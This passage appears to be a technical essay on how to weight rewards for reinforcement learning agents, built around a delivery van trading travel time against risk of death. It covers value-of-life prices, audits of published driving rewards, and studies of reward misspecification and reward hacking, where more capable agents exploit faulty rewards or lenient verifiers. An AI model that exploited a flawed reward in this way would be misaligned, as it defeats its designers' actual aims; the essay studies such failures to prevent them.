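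In the example, a child runs after a ball. On a quiet street, Kraus and colleagues put the burden of braking at 28,000 dollars. If the vehicle did not brake, the child would have a 60% chance of dying and a 25% chance of a serious injury. That is an expected loss of 1,162,965 dollars, so the vehicle should have braked. On a busy highway, braking would make the car behind hit the vehicle and might kill its passenger, so they put the burden at 1,878,000 dollars. This exceeds the expected loss to the child of 868,190 dollars, so they judge that driving on was acceptable.

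If the designer uses the van's prices for the child, the expected loss on the highway rises to about 5.6 million dollars and the answer reverses. But the burden seems to consist almost entirely of the passenger's death, valued at the old price. If the designer values that death at 12 million dollars too, the burden is about 12 million and the original answer stands. When there are deaths on both sides of the comparison, the price matters little as long as the designer uses the same one for both.

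The choice of prices determines the decision when the tradeoff is against money. Suppose the equipment needed to prevent the crash on the quiet street cost 3 million dollars. With economic costs alone, the expected loss is 1.2 million, which would not justify the equipment. With the van's prices, the expected loss is about 7.5 million, so the equipment is required.

For a reward that represents everyone's interests, payments for reductions in risk are a better starting point than insurance payouts, even though they are uncertain. Such a reward should reflect the harm itself, whereas insurance payouts measure what a firm owes under a particular legal system, an amount that legal caps are meant to limit. Kraus and colleagues say that no source of loss figures is better than another, because it is so difficult to price life, pain and suffering, and they leave the choice to specialists. But this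 difference in what the sources measure is a reason to prefer one despite that difficulty.

Some costs that insurers pay still belong in the reward. The OECD chapter *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises adding treatment and hospital costs to the value of a statistical life. It also warns against counting the same health effects both as illness and as death.

### Whether the price should depend on income

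Wage studies and surveys find that richer people pay more to reduce a risk. The OECD reports average estimates of 7.1 million dollars in high-income countries and 0.9 million in low- and middle-income ones. After adjusting for income and population, the OECD recommends 8.4 million for the European Union and 2.7 million for the world as a whole. To adapt a group's figure to one country, the usual formula is

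country's price = group's price × (country's income / group's income)^e

where e, the income elasticity, is 1 if the price rises in proportion to income. A country with half the EU's average income would use 4.2 million dollars with e = 1 and 5.9 million with e = 0.5. The OECD recommends 1 as the default. Doucouliagos, Stanley and Viscusi (2014), in *Publication selection and the income elasticity*, found an elasticity clearly below 1 after correcting for selective publication, so the standard formula may set the price too low in poorer countries.

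Supporters of adjusting argue that it respects how people would spend their own money. If a poor town has to spend 12 million dollars for each road death it prevents, it may have less for clinics or clean water that its residents want more. Opponents object that the adjustment assigns a lower value to a death in a poor country, and OHE makes the same point about using rich countries' estimates elsewhere.

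The argument about people's own money is convincing when the same people pay for safety and benefit from it. It fails for a van that drives through a poor district to deliver to a rich one. With a lower price of death in the poor district, the van would take more risk there so that customers in the rich district got their parcels sooner. A single price for everyone on the route avoids this. The OECD also allows a single price for countries that decide on a common policy, though it usually recommends different prices.

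The dispute matters less for the van than the dollar figures suggest. If income halves and the prices of a minute and a death also halve, to 15 cents and 6 million dollars, the ratio is still 40 million minutes per death. If e is 0.5 for deaths but the price of a minute halves, the ratio rises to 57 million. Income matters more when the firm compares deaths with something that costs the same everywhere, such as an imported sensor.

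### Age, illness and disability

A price per death gives a child and a ninety-year-old the same weight, while a price per year of life gives the child more. Suppose 12 million dollars represents 40 remaining years, or 300,000 dollars a year. A child with 70 years left would then count for 21 million dollars and a care-home resident with 10 years left for 3 million. The van would take seven times as much risk with the resident's life as with the child's to save the same amount of time.

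Supporters reply that a person who dies young loses more, and that a health service would be unlikely to rate a treatment that adds one month as highly as one that adds 50 years. But people's willingness to pay need not fall in proportion to their remaining years, since someone with less time left may also have fewer other uses for the money. Banzhaf thinks emerging evidence could support an adjustment for age. The OECD considers the evidence too weak and recommends no adjustment, even for children.

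Quality-adjusted life years raise a more serious dispute. Suppose a drug gives two patients ten more years of life. One will spend them in full health and the other with a disability that the table rates at 0.6. The first gains 10 quality-adjusted years and the second gains 6. At 30,000 pounds per quality-adjusted year, the drug is worth 300,000 pounds for the first patient and 180,000 for the second. If it costs 200,000 pounds per patient, a health service that applied the threshold strictly would give it to the first and refuse it to the second because of the disability.

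Critics call it discrimination to discount a life because of disability, and the US Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurer for older people, from deciding coverage with a threshold that does so. Another problem is that the figures in the table depend on who gives the ratings, because people who live with a condition often rate it as less bad than people who only imagine it.

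Defenders point out that the same scale also counts the benefit of treating the condition. Restoring the second patient to full health for ten years would gain 0.4 × 10, or 4 quality-adjusted years. If the designer sets life with the disability at 1 to avoid discrimination, curing it adds no quality-adjusted years. One compromise counts every added year as a full year, but still counts improvements in the years the patient would have lived anyway. Ten added years with a painful illness then count the same as ten added years without it, though many patients would disagree. The designer has to choose the least bad of these results, and collecting more data won't settle which one that is.

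The van or the pump can also become inconsistent if its designer mixes prices from different departments. At 30,000 pounds per quality-adjusted year, preventing a death that loses 40 such years is worth 1.2 million pounds, far below the transport price of 12 million dollars. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions and Health Improvements* (2026) proposes estimating the value of a statistical life and of a quality-adjusted year within one framework, so that departments can decide consistently. Until such estimates exist, a designer should avoid pricing the same death both ways.

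### Outside the situations the experts studied

Crash tables describe crashes by human drivers, so their average cost per crash can become wrong if an agent changes the mix of crashes. Suppose that out of 100 claims, 95 are bumper repairs at 800 dollars each and 5 are written-off vans at 40,000 dollars each. The average is 2,760 dollars. If the agent learns to avoid 90% of the bumper repairs but none of the write-offs, the average rises to about 14,300 dollars.

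The mistake gets worse if the agent trains on the old average. It will prefer one write-off to two bumper repairs, because the reward deducts 2,760 dollars for the first and 5,520 for the second, while the actual costs are 40,000 and 1,600. Deducting the cost of the damage instead of a fixed amount per crash prevents this, but only for kinds of damage that somebody has priced. Kraus and colleagues expect unusual situations to be missing from their table and suggest estimating those losses from more general records.

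A fleet can also concentrate risks that used to be spread out. Suppose each van trip along a short cut adds a one-in-a-million risk of a death, shared equally among 100 residents. At 20,000 trips a year, each resident faces an extra 1-in-5,000 risk of death every year. Surveys have covered risks of about that size, so the price may still be accurate. But the residents bear all the risk, while customers across the city save time. The expected return is the same as if the fleet had spread the risk over a million people.

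The kind of death may also matter. Banzhaf cites evidence that Japanese households would pay more to avoid a risk from nuclear power than an equal risk from fossil fuels. People might similarly fear a driverless van more than an ordinary one. Banzhaf considers the evidence too limited to adjust for such differences, so the designer can't look up a premium for driverless vehicles.

Preferences also change over time. The OECD describes two identical surveys of cancer risk in which the value of a statistical life rose by 41% between 2014 and 2019. In a repeated survey in China, it rose by a factor of 25 in 11 years. Routine updates can't keep up with a rise that large, since a designer who raises the price by 2% a year with income will have raised it by only 24% after 11 years.

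Like expert figures, driving records and people's comparisons can become outdated or fail to cover new situations. An official price at least has a written method behind it, which helps the designer notice when the price has either problem.

### Harms that some people refuse to trade

Another objection is that a programmer has no right to trade a death for any number of minutes. The programmer could instead rank the outcomes and give safety absolute priority. Li and Okhrin describe an earlier system that ranks road users and reduces the risk to each in that order. But strictly putting deaths before minutes would keep the van in the depot, because every trip has some risk.

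Any policy that lets the van out therefore implies a rate at which it accepts risk, which can be expressed as the indifference point between driving and staying parked. Knox and colleagues use the fact that 16-year-olds may drive and drunk people may not to derive very rough limits on the risk that US society accepts. Designers who refuse to think about the rate can end up accepting more risk. Even the most cautious of the nine published reward functions that Knox and colleagues could test would score driving above staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

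A second alternative is to limit the risk instead of pricing it, as Li and Okhrin did in some of their agents. Their training method maximises

expected return − λ × (expected risk − limit)

and adjusts λ, which is never negative, until the agent keeps to the limit. The number λ is the return that the agent gives up per unit of risk, so the price comes back as a result of the limit.

Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million risk of a death per trip, and the van can choose among three routes:

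| Route | Minutes | Risk of a death |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 30 | 2 in a million |
| Middle | 50 | 1 in a million |
| Slow | 90 | 0.5 in a million |

The van takes the middle route, which is 20 minutes longer than the fast one and avoids a one-in-a-million risk of a death, a rate of 20 million minutes per death. Another 40 minutes would avoid half of the remaining risk, a rate of 80 million, but the van does not take that route. The limit therefore implies a rate between 20 and 80 million minutes per death on this trip. On another trip, where reducing the risk from 1.1 to 1 in a million takes three more hours, the same limit implies a rate of at least 1.8 billion. Using one fixed rate for all trips could prevent more deaths for the same total delay, because the extra time would be spent where it reduces the risk most.

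Unlike a reward weight on risk, a limit stops the van from putting a large risk on one person to save many others a little time. A designer can use both, with a weight for ordinary risks and a cap on the risk to any one person.

The argument that every driving policy implies a rate also leaves part of the moral objection unanswered. It shows that the van must accept some risk, but not that it may choose whom to hit by comparing prices. An ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry made this distinction in its 2017 rules. It accepted automated driving if it does less harm than human drivers. It banned choosing between potential victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and setting one victim off against another, but allowed general programming that reduces the number of injuries.

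The commission's rules are compatible with a price per death for choosing roads and speeds, as long as the price is the same for everyone, but they conflict with it in emergencies. When danger is unavoidable, the rules require a vehicle to accept damage to property if this prevents injury to people. At 12 million dollars per death, a 1-in-10,000 risk of a death costs 1,200 dollars, so the van would accept that risk to avoid a 3,000-dollar repair. The designer can add a rule that puts people before property in emergencies, but then has to decide how likely an injury must be before the rule applies. If any risk is enough, the van can't drive, and any higher threshold trades some risk of injury for property and time.

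## How much errors in the weights matter, and whether to fix one set

The van's reward uses 40 million minutes per death, but published estimates run from about 5 to 90 million. Whether that spread matters depends on the trips the van has to make. The fast road adds a one-in-a-million risk of a death, so if only time and deaths count, it is the better road when

minutes saved > r / 1,000,000

| Minutes saved | Ratio at which the better road changes | How far the true ratio must be from 40 million to reverse the choice |
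|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 million | More than 75% below |
| 30 | 30 million | More than 25% below |
| 38 | 38 million | More than 5% below |
| 60 | 60 million | More than 50% above |

For a 10-minute saving, the van takes the slow road at any ratio above 10 million, so it doesn't matter whether the right figure is 28 million or 90 million. For a 30-minute saving, the threshold is 30 million. A ratio of 40 million still leads to the slow road, but one just over 25% lower would switch the van to the fast road, as would Banzhaf's central value, which comes to 27 million.

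Choosing the wrong road does little harm if the two roads are almost equally good. Suppose the time saved varies evenly from 0 to 100 minutes across the firm's trips, and the true ratio is 40 million. A van that uses 20 million instead will wrongly take the fast road whenever that road saves between 20 and 40 minutes. This happens on a fifth of trips, with an average loss of 10 minutes, so the loss across all trips averages 2 minutes per trip. With 30 million, the van chooses wrongly on a tenth of trips, with an average loss of 5 minutes, so the loss across all trips averages half a minute. Halving the error quarters the loss because wrong choices become half as common and, on average, half as harmful.

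For this fleet, getting the order of magnitude right matters much more than choosing between 28 and 40 million. With a ratio of 4 million, ten times too low, the van makes the wrong choice on 36% of trips and loses the equivalent of 6.5 minutes per trip. Over a million trips, that is 360,000 extra drives on the fast road and 0.36 expected deaths. With 400 million, ten times too high, it never takes the fast road and loses 18 minutes per trip, so putting a very high weight on death as a precaution also leads to worse choices.

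### An audit of published driving rewards

Published rewards have been wrong by far more than a factor of ten. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten closely, mostly by writing to the authors, because only one of the ten fully described its task.

For nine of the ten reward functions, returns could be estimated for a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and staying parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of these seven adds a point for every metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for the worst collision damage on its scale. Driving half of a one-kilometre trip therefore earns about 500 points, and the crash subtracts at most the points earned by driving 0.02 millimetres.

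The other two rewards put the three outcomes in the right order, so Knox and colleagues tested them with gambles. They solved for the indifference point p between driving and staying parked, then converted it into a distance:

kilometres per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half trip before the crash.

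Distances can be compared with crash statistics. US records give police-reported crashes per kilometre by driver age, and the rates for 16- and 17-year-olds are among the highest. Knox and colleagues multiplied those rates by 37 to estimate the rate for drunk drivers of the same age. Society lets 16- and 17-year-olds drive sober but not drunk, so the risk it accepts should lie roughly between the two rates. None of the nine rewards required driving to be safer than a drunk teenager's.

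The reward for driving through crowds, which was the most cautious, shows how the calculation works. Its trips are about 40 metres long. A parked car loses a point per second until a two-minute limit, so it returns −120. Knox and colleagues put the crash at −515.71, and their method gives about −31.4 for a successful trip. Then

p / (1 − p) = (515.71 − 120) / (120 − 31.4) ≈ 4.5

and the reward accepts one crash every 200 metres.

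The −515.71 figure looks like a mistake. The formula subtracts 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision, which is about 2,330 points at the trip's average speed of 1.35 metres per second. The published total subtracts only 500, the penalty at a speed of zero. With 2,330, a crash about every kilometre is acceptable under this reward. The conclusion still holds, because Knox and colleagues found that this reward would allow 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate, and a correction by a factor of five doesn't close that gap.

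The comparison with human drivers is also rough because police reports miss small bumps that a simulator counts as collisions, which makes the humans look safer. One of the nine rewards also came from a racing game and was never meant for real roads.

A light crash penalty can also help during training. An agent that still drives badly may correctly learn from a heavy penalty that it should not drive, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or raising the penalty to its true value during training. Either way, the designer needs to know the true value and keep it separate from any temporary one.

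### Tuning weights by trial and error

The rewards in the audit came mostly from trial and error. Eight sets of authors described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the features or weights until the agent behaved acceptably. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied this practice in an experiment with small learning algorithms and mostly student participants. It is best read as a historical record of how trained people tuned rewards at the time.

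The researchers asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for the food-and-water world mentioned earlier, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be not hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Each reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants had an hour to choose these numbers, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. There was a bonus for the ten best agents.

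When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour if the agent optimised them fully, compared with 47% when food and water were farthest apart. Most participants had ranked the four situations by how good they seemed and assigned numbers to match, without working out how the numbers would add up over time.

Reward weights that rank the states in a plausible order can still produce an agent that never eats. One participant chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty only, 0.3 for hungry only and 1 for neither. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that doesn't get thirsty on the way earns 9 × 0.3 walking to the food, about 10 × 1 while eating, and 9 × (−1) walking back hungry and thirsty. That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Standing at the water and drinking earns 0.3 per step, so the agent stays there.

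Booth and colleagues also found that participants fitted their rewards to one particular algorithm. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is somewhat harsh because it replaced the participants' own algorithms and settings. In cleaner computer experiments, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order.

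If a weight survives this kind of tuning, we know that it helps a particular algorithm learn a particular task, but not whether anyone would accept the tradeoff it expresses. An actuary's or economist's figure does describe a tradeoff, but may be hard for an algorithm to learn from.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong weights

The audit and the tuning study compare rewards with what people want, but neither isolates the effect of a wrong weight. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) isolated that effect by writing both true and faulty rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They trained agents on each of nine faulty rewards and scored the agents by the corresponding true reward. They repeated this with neural networks of very different sizes to see what happens as agents become more capable.

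Four of the nine rewards had the right features and the wrong weights:

| Task | Error | Did larger networks do worse by the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, with a sudden drop |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |

In the other five, the reward replaced or left out a feature, or measured it in too small an area, and four of the five went wrong. So wrong weights did less damage than wrong features, though nine cases can't establish a general rule. The two kinds of error also overlap. One of the five left out the political cost of a lockdown, which is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The Atari result holds only for network size. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent on that reward for longer, its true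 return first rose and then fell.

In Pan and colleagues' insulin example, the faulty reward counted only the risk to the patient's health, while the true reward counted money, using published prices of 1,350 dollars for an emergency visit and 32 cents for a unit of insulin. One visit therefore costs as much as about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues chose this true reward to represent a patient who can barely afford insulin. A patient who would pay well over 1,350 dollars to avoid an emergency visit might prefer the policy trained on the supposedly faulty reward.

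A more capable agent can do more harm with the same wrong weights because it finds options that a weaker one misses. Suppose the true ratio is 40 million but the van uses 20 million. If the fast road saves 10 minutes and adds a one-in-a-million risk, the van computes 10 − 20 = −10 and correctly takes the slow road. A better route planner then finds a short cut that saves 45 minutes and adds a two-in-a-million risk. The van computes 45 − 40 = 5 and takes it, but the true value is 45 − 80 = −35. The same error in the ratio now makes each trip worse by the equivalent of 35 minutes. With the right ratio, extra options could not have made the van's best choice worse.

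### Rewards that are nearly right

Testing a reward on existing trips doesn't show that it can be trusted, even if it agrees closely with people's judgements. Pan and colleagues found that true and faulty rewards were positively correlated in most of their tasks, including ones where the agent ended up doing badly.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) defines the correlation between the written and the true reward using only the situations that some existing policy encounters. In other situations, the two rewards can differ by any amount. For example, if the records contain neither deaths nor estimates of risk, a reward that counts a death as 40 minutes and one that counts it as 40 million minutes are perfectly correlated.

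Liu and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much a new policy improves the true reward. Let c be the correlation, g the gain in the written reward over the existing policy, and D a measure of how differently the new policy distributes its time over situations and actions. With both rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1 under the existing policy,

true improvement ≥ c × g − √(1 − c²) × √(D − g²)

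With a correlation of 0.9 and a gain of 1, the limit is 0.9 − 0.44 × 1 = 0.46 when D is 2, so the new policy is certainly better. When D is 10, the limit is 0.9 − 0.44 × 3 = −0.41, so the new policy may be worse than the old one. A reward that is safe for a small change in behaviour can therefore be unsafe for a large one. The limit also requires that the new policy only enters situations that the old one entered.

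An error can do harm even when it is too small to change which behaviour is best. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses training methods that gradually make better-scoring outputs more probable. If an agent often produces a bad output that the reward scores above the agent's current average but below the best output, training first makes the bad output more common and can stall there for a long time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies rewards that only accept or reject an answer. If the checker accepts some answers that exploit its flaws, they earn the same reward as accepted correct answers, so the reward does not push the agent back towards the correct ones.

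If most of a reward is right, a designer may prefer to repair it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the written reward and add a learned correction:

repaired reward = written reward + correction

One way to correct a written reward is to train an agent on it, have someone compare the agent's trajectories with those of a safe reference policy, and fit a correction to the answers. The fitting method keeps the correction near zero where the written reward already matched the person's comparisons. Where it didn't, the method tends to lower the reward of the worse trajectory, on the assumption that errors in written rewards usually make them too high. The process then repeats with the corrected reward.

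On the tasks from Pan and colleagues, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that repairing a reward worked at least as well as learning one from scratch and needed substantially fewer comparisons. Software made those comparisons using the true reward. But a person who watches the van take the dangerous short cut will almost always see it arrive safely 45 minutes early, and will approve. To correct the weight on a death this way, the person comparing trips has to be shown the risk of each trip as well as its result.

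### Learning several policies and choosing later

All of these methods end with one reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning postpones choosing the weights by learning a good policy for each of many possible sets. The designer records each policy's expected total for every outcome feature, so scoring the policies under new weights takes only a weighted sum and no new training. Knox and colleagues suggest this for driving because some prices, such as the price of fuel, change often.

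The van's fast, middle and slow routes take 30, 50 and 90 minutes, with risks of 2, 1 and 0.5 in a million. The fast route is best if r is below 20 million, the middle one if r is between 20 and 80 million, and the slow one if r is above 80 million. The firm can compare the three routes and their consequences instead of estimating r. If everyone agrees that r is between 20 and 80 million, they can choose the middle route without agreeing on an exact value.

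Somebody has to pick a policy before the van leaves, however, and picking the middle route implies a ratio even if nobody writes one down. The list of policies can also become very long when there are many features. Weighted sums also leave out some options. For example, a fourth route of 75 minutes with a risk of 0.8 in a million is not best for any r, because using the middle route on 60% of trips and the slow one on the rest gives the same average risk and takes 66 minutes on average.

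### Capping a harm

A designer who doesn't want to put a value on deaths can cap the risk and let the van minimise time below the cap. The cap still implies a tradeoff ratio between time and risk. Economists call this ratio the shadow price, and it is the time the van would save per unit of added risk if the cap were slightly looser.

Suppose the cap is an average of 0.8 deaths per million trips. The quickest way to meet it is the mixture of middle and slow routes with an average of 66 minutes. Raising the cap to 0.9 lets the van use the middle route on 80% of trips, and the average falls to 58 minutes. So

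shadow price = (66 − 58) minutes / 0.0000001 deaths = 80 million minutes per death

The training method that adjusts a multiplier λ on risk arrives at the same number. The van is willing to mix the two routes only if they have the same total cost:

50 + λ × 0.000001 = 90 + λ × 0.0000005

which gives λ = 80 million. A van with a weight of 80 million minutes on a death would be indifferent between the two routes, so the cap and the weight support the same behaviour.

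| Cap, deaths per million trips | Average minutes | Shadow price, minutes per death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 66 | 80 million |
| 1 | 50 | Anything from 20 to 80 million |
| 1.5 | 40 | 20 million |
| Above 2 | 30 | Zero |

Raising the cap from 0.8 to 1.5 cuts the weight given to a death by three quarters, though whoever sets the cap probably won't think of it that way. A cap above 2 has no effect, and the van then makes no further reductions in risk, even those that would take only a second. A cap below 0.5 can't be met on these routes.

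This makes the expert figure useful even to a designer who prefers caps. After training, they can read off λ and compare it with the official 40 million. If λ is far higher, the firm is spending time on this risk that would prevent more deaths elsewhere. If λ is far lower, the cap is probably too loose. A strict cap may still be justified if it protects one person from bearing most of the risk, and the comparison shows how much the firm gives up for that protection.

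### Ranking outcomes in strict order

A strict, or lexicographic, order ranks options by the most important outcome and uses the next only to break ties. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) presents a method for learning such orders from people's choices, with examples from cancer treatment and organ transplants. It also cites evidence that people often reason this way.

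Exact ties are rare, so a strict order would keep the van in the depot. Hüyük and colleagues therefore allow for small differences that don't count. The probability that one option is significantly better on a given objective is

1 / (1 + e^(−α × (gap − ε)))

where ε is the tolerance and α is how consistently the person chooses. The next objective matters only when the options don't differ significantly on the ones above it.

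The tolerance implies a tradeoff, because any saving of time justifies extra risk up to the tolerance and none justifies more. It can also make choices cyclic. Suppose the tolerance is 0.6 in a million, the choice between any two routes is always the same, and the fast route is replaced with one that takes 40 minutes at a risk of 1.5 in a million. The middle route beats the slow one on time, and the 40-minute route beats the middle one on time, because the risks in each pair differ by only 0.5 in a million. But the slow route beats the 40-minute one on risk, because their risks differ by 1 in a million. No single reward could produce these three choices, because each route loses to another.

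Driving researchers often avoid the problem by turning the order back into weights. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) arranges the aims of driving in levels, scales each from 0 to 1, and multiplies the reward at each lower level by another factor of β, a number below 1. If β is 0.5, each level counts half as much as the one above. The reward also penalises risky positions before any collision happens and doesn't penalise waiting, which reduces the incentive for a blocked car to drive into the obstacle. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, this reward led to 21% fewer collisions on average than earlier rewards.

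That improves behaviour, but the order doesn't make the tradeoffs acceptable. At the top level, arriving earns up to 1 point and a collision at full speed loses 1. If a car that never sets off gets 0, these rewards alone favour driving whenever the chance of success is above 50%. The penalty for a collision at almost no speed is 0.5, only half the penalty at full speed. Abouelazm and colleagues tuned the overall weight on this level by experiment, but changing it would not alter either ratio.

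### Acting well for every ratio that fits the evidence

The remaining option is to keep the whole feasible set of weights and look for behaviour that does reasonably well whichever weights in it are right. Unlike averaging the reward over the possible weights, this needs no prior over their ratio.

In *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show how to choose among rewards that all fit the evidence. They first define the error of using one reward when another is true, based on what the reward is for, such as planning or predicting behaviour. They then choose the reward whose largest possible error, across all the rewards that fit, is smallest. Most other methods return any reward that fits.

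The evidence may rule out that reward. In their example, a driver who is late does 100 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50. The driver might always speed, or might speed only when late. For a day without time pressure, the first explanation predicts a speed of 100 and the second predicts 50. A reward that predicts 75 is certainly wrong, but by at most 25, whereas either of the others could be wrong by 50.

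For the van, suppose the evidence puts r between 10 and 60 million, and the fast road saves s minutes, with s between 10 and 60. Taking the slow road loses at most s − 10 minutes, if r is 10 million. Taking the fast road loses at most 60 − s minutes, if r is 60 million. These worst-case losses are equal when s is 35, so the van minimizes its worst-case loss by acting as if r were 35 million.

This answer depends on the unit in which the designer measures the loss, so it still involves a value judgement. Measured in millionths of a death, the slow road loses at most s/10 − 1 and the fast road at most 1 − s/60. These are equal when s is about 17, so the van should act as if r were about 17 million. A designer who maximises the worst possible return, instead of limiting the worst loss, gets 60 million. All three rules are cautious in some sense, but they disagree about which road to take when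 the fast road saves 30 minutes.

The guarantee also assumes that the true ratio is in the feasible set. If the drivers misjudged the risk, the true ratio may be outside the set, and no choice within the set protects against that.

Liu and colleagues apply the worst-case idea during training. Their agent maximises its return under the least favourable reward that still has the required correlation with the written one. In five simulated tasks, it had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that only penalised departures from existing behaviour. Without further information, though, the least favourable reward can be absurd, such as one under which every road the fleet has never used counts as a disaster.

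Known features help because a second version of the method requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of features that the designer lists, so the designer can read the worst case as a set of weights. If the van's worst case depends on an implausible weight for hard braking, the designer can ask the logistics manager for a range and rule that weight out. If it depends on the weight for a death, safety economists can provide the range. The van then no longer has to prepare for ratios that nobody would defend.
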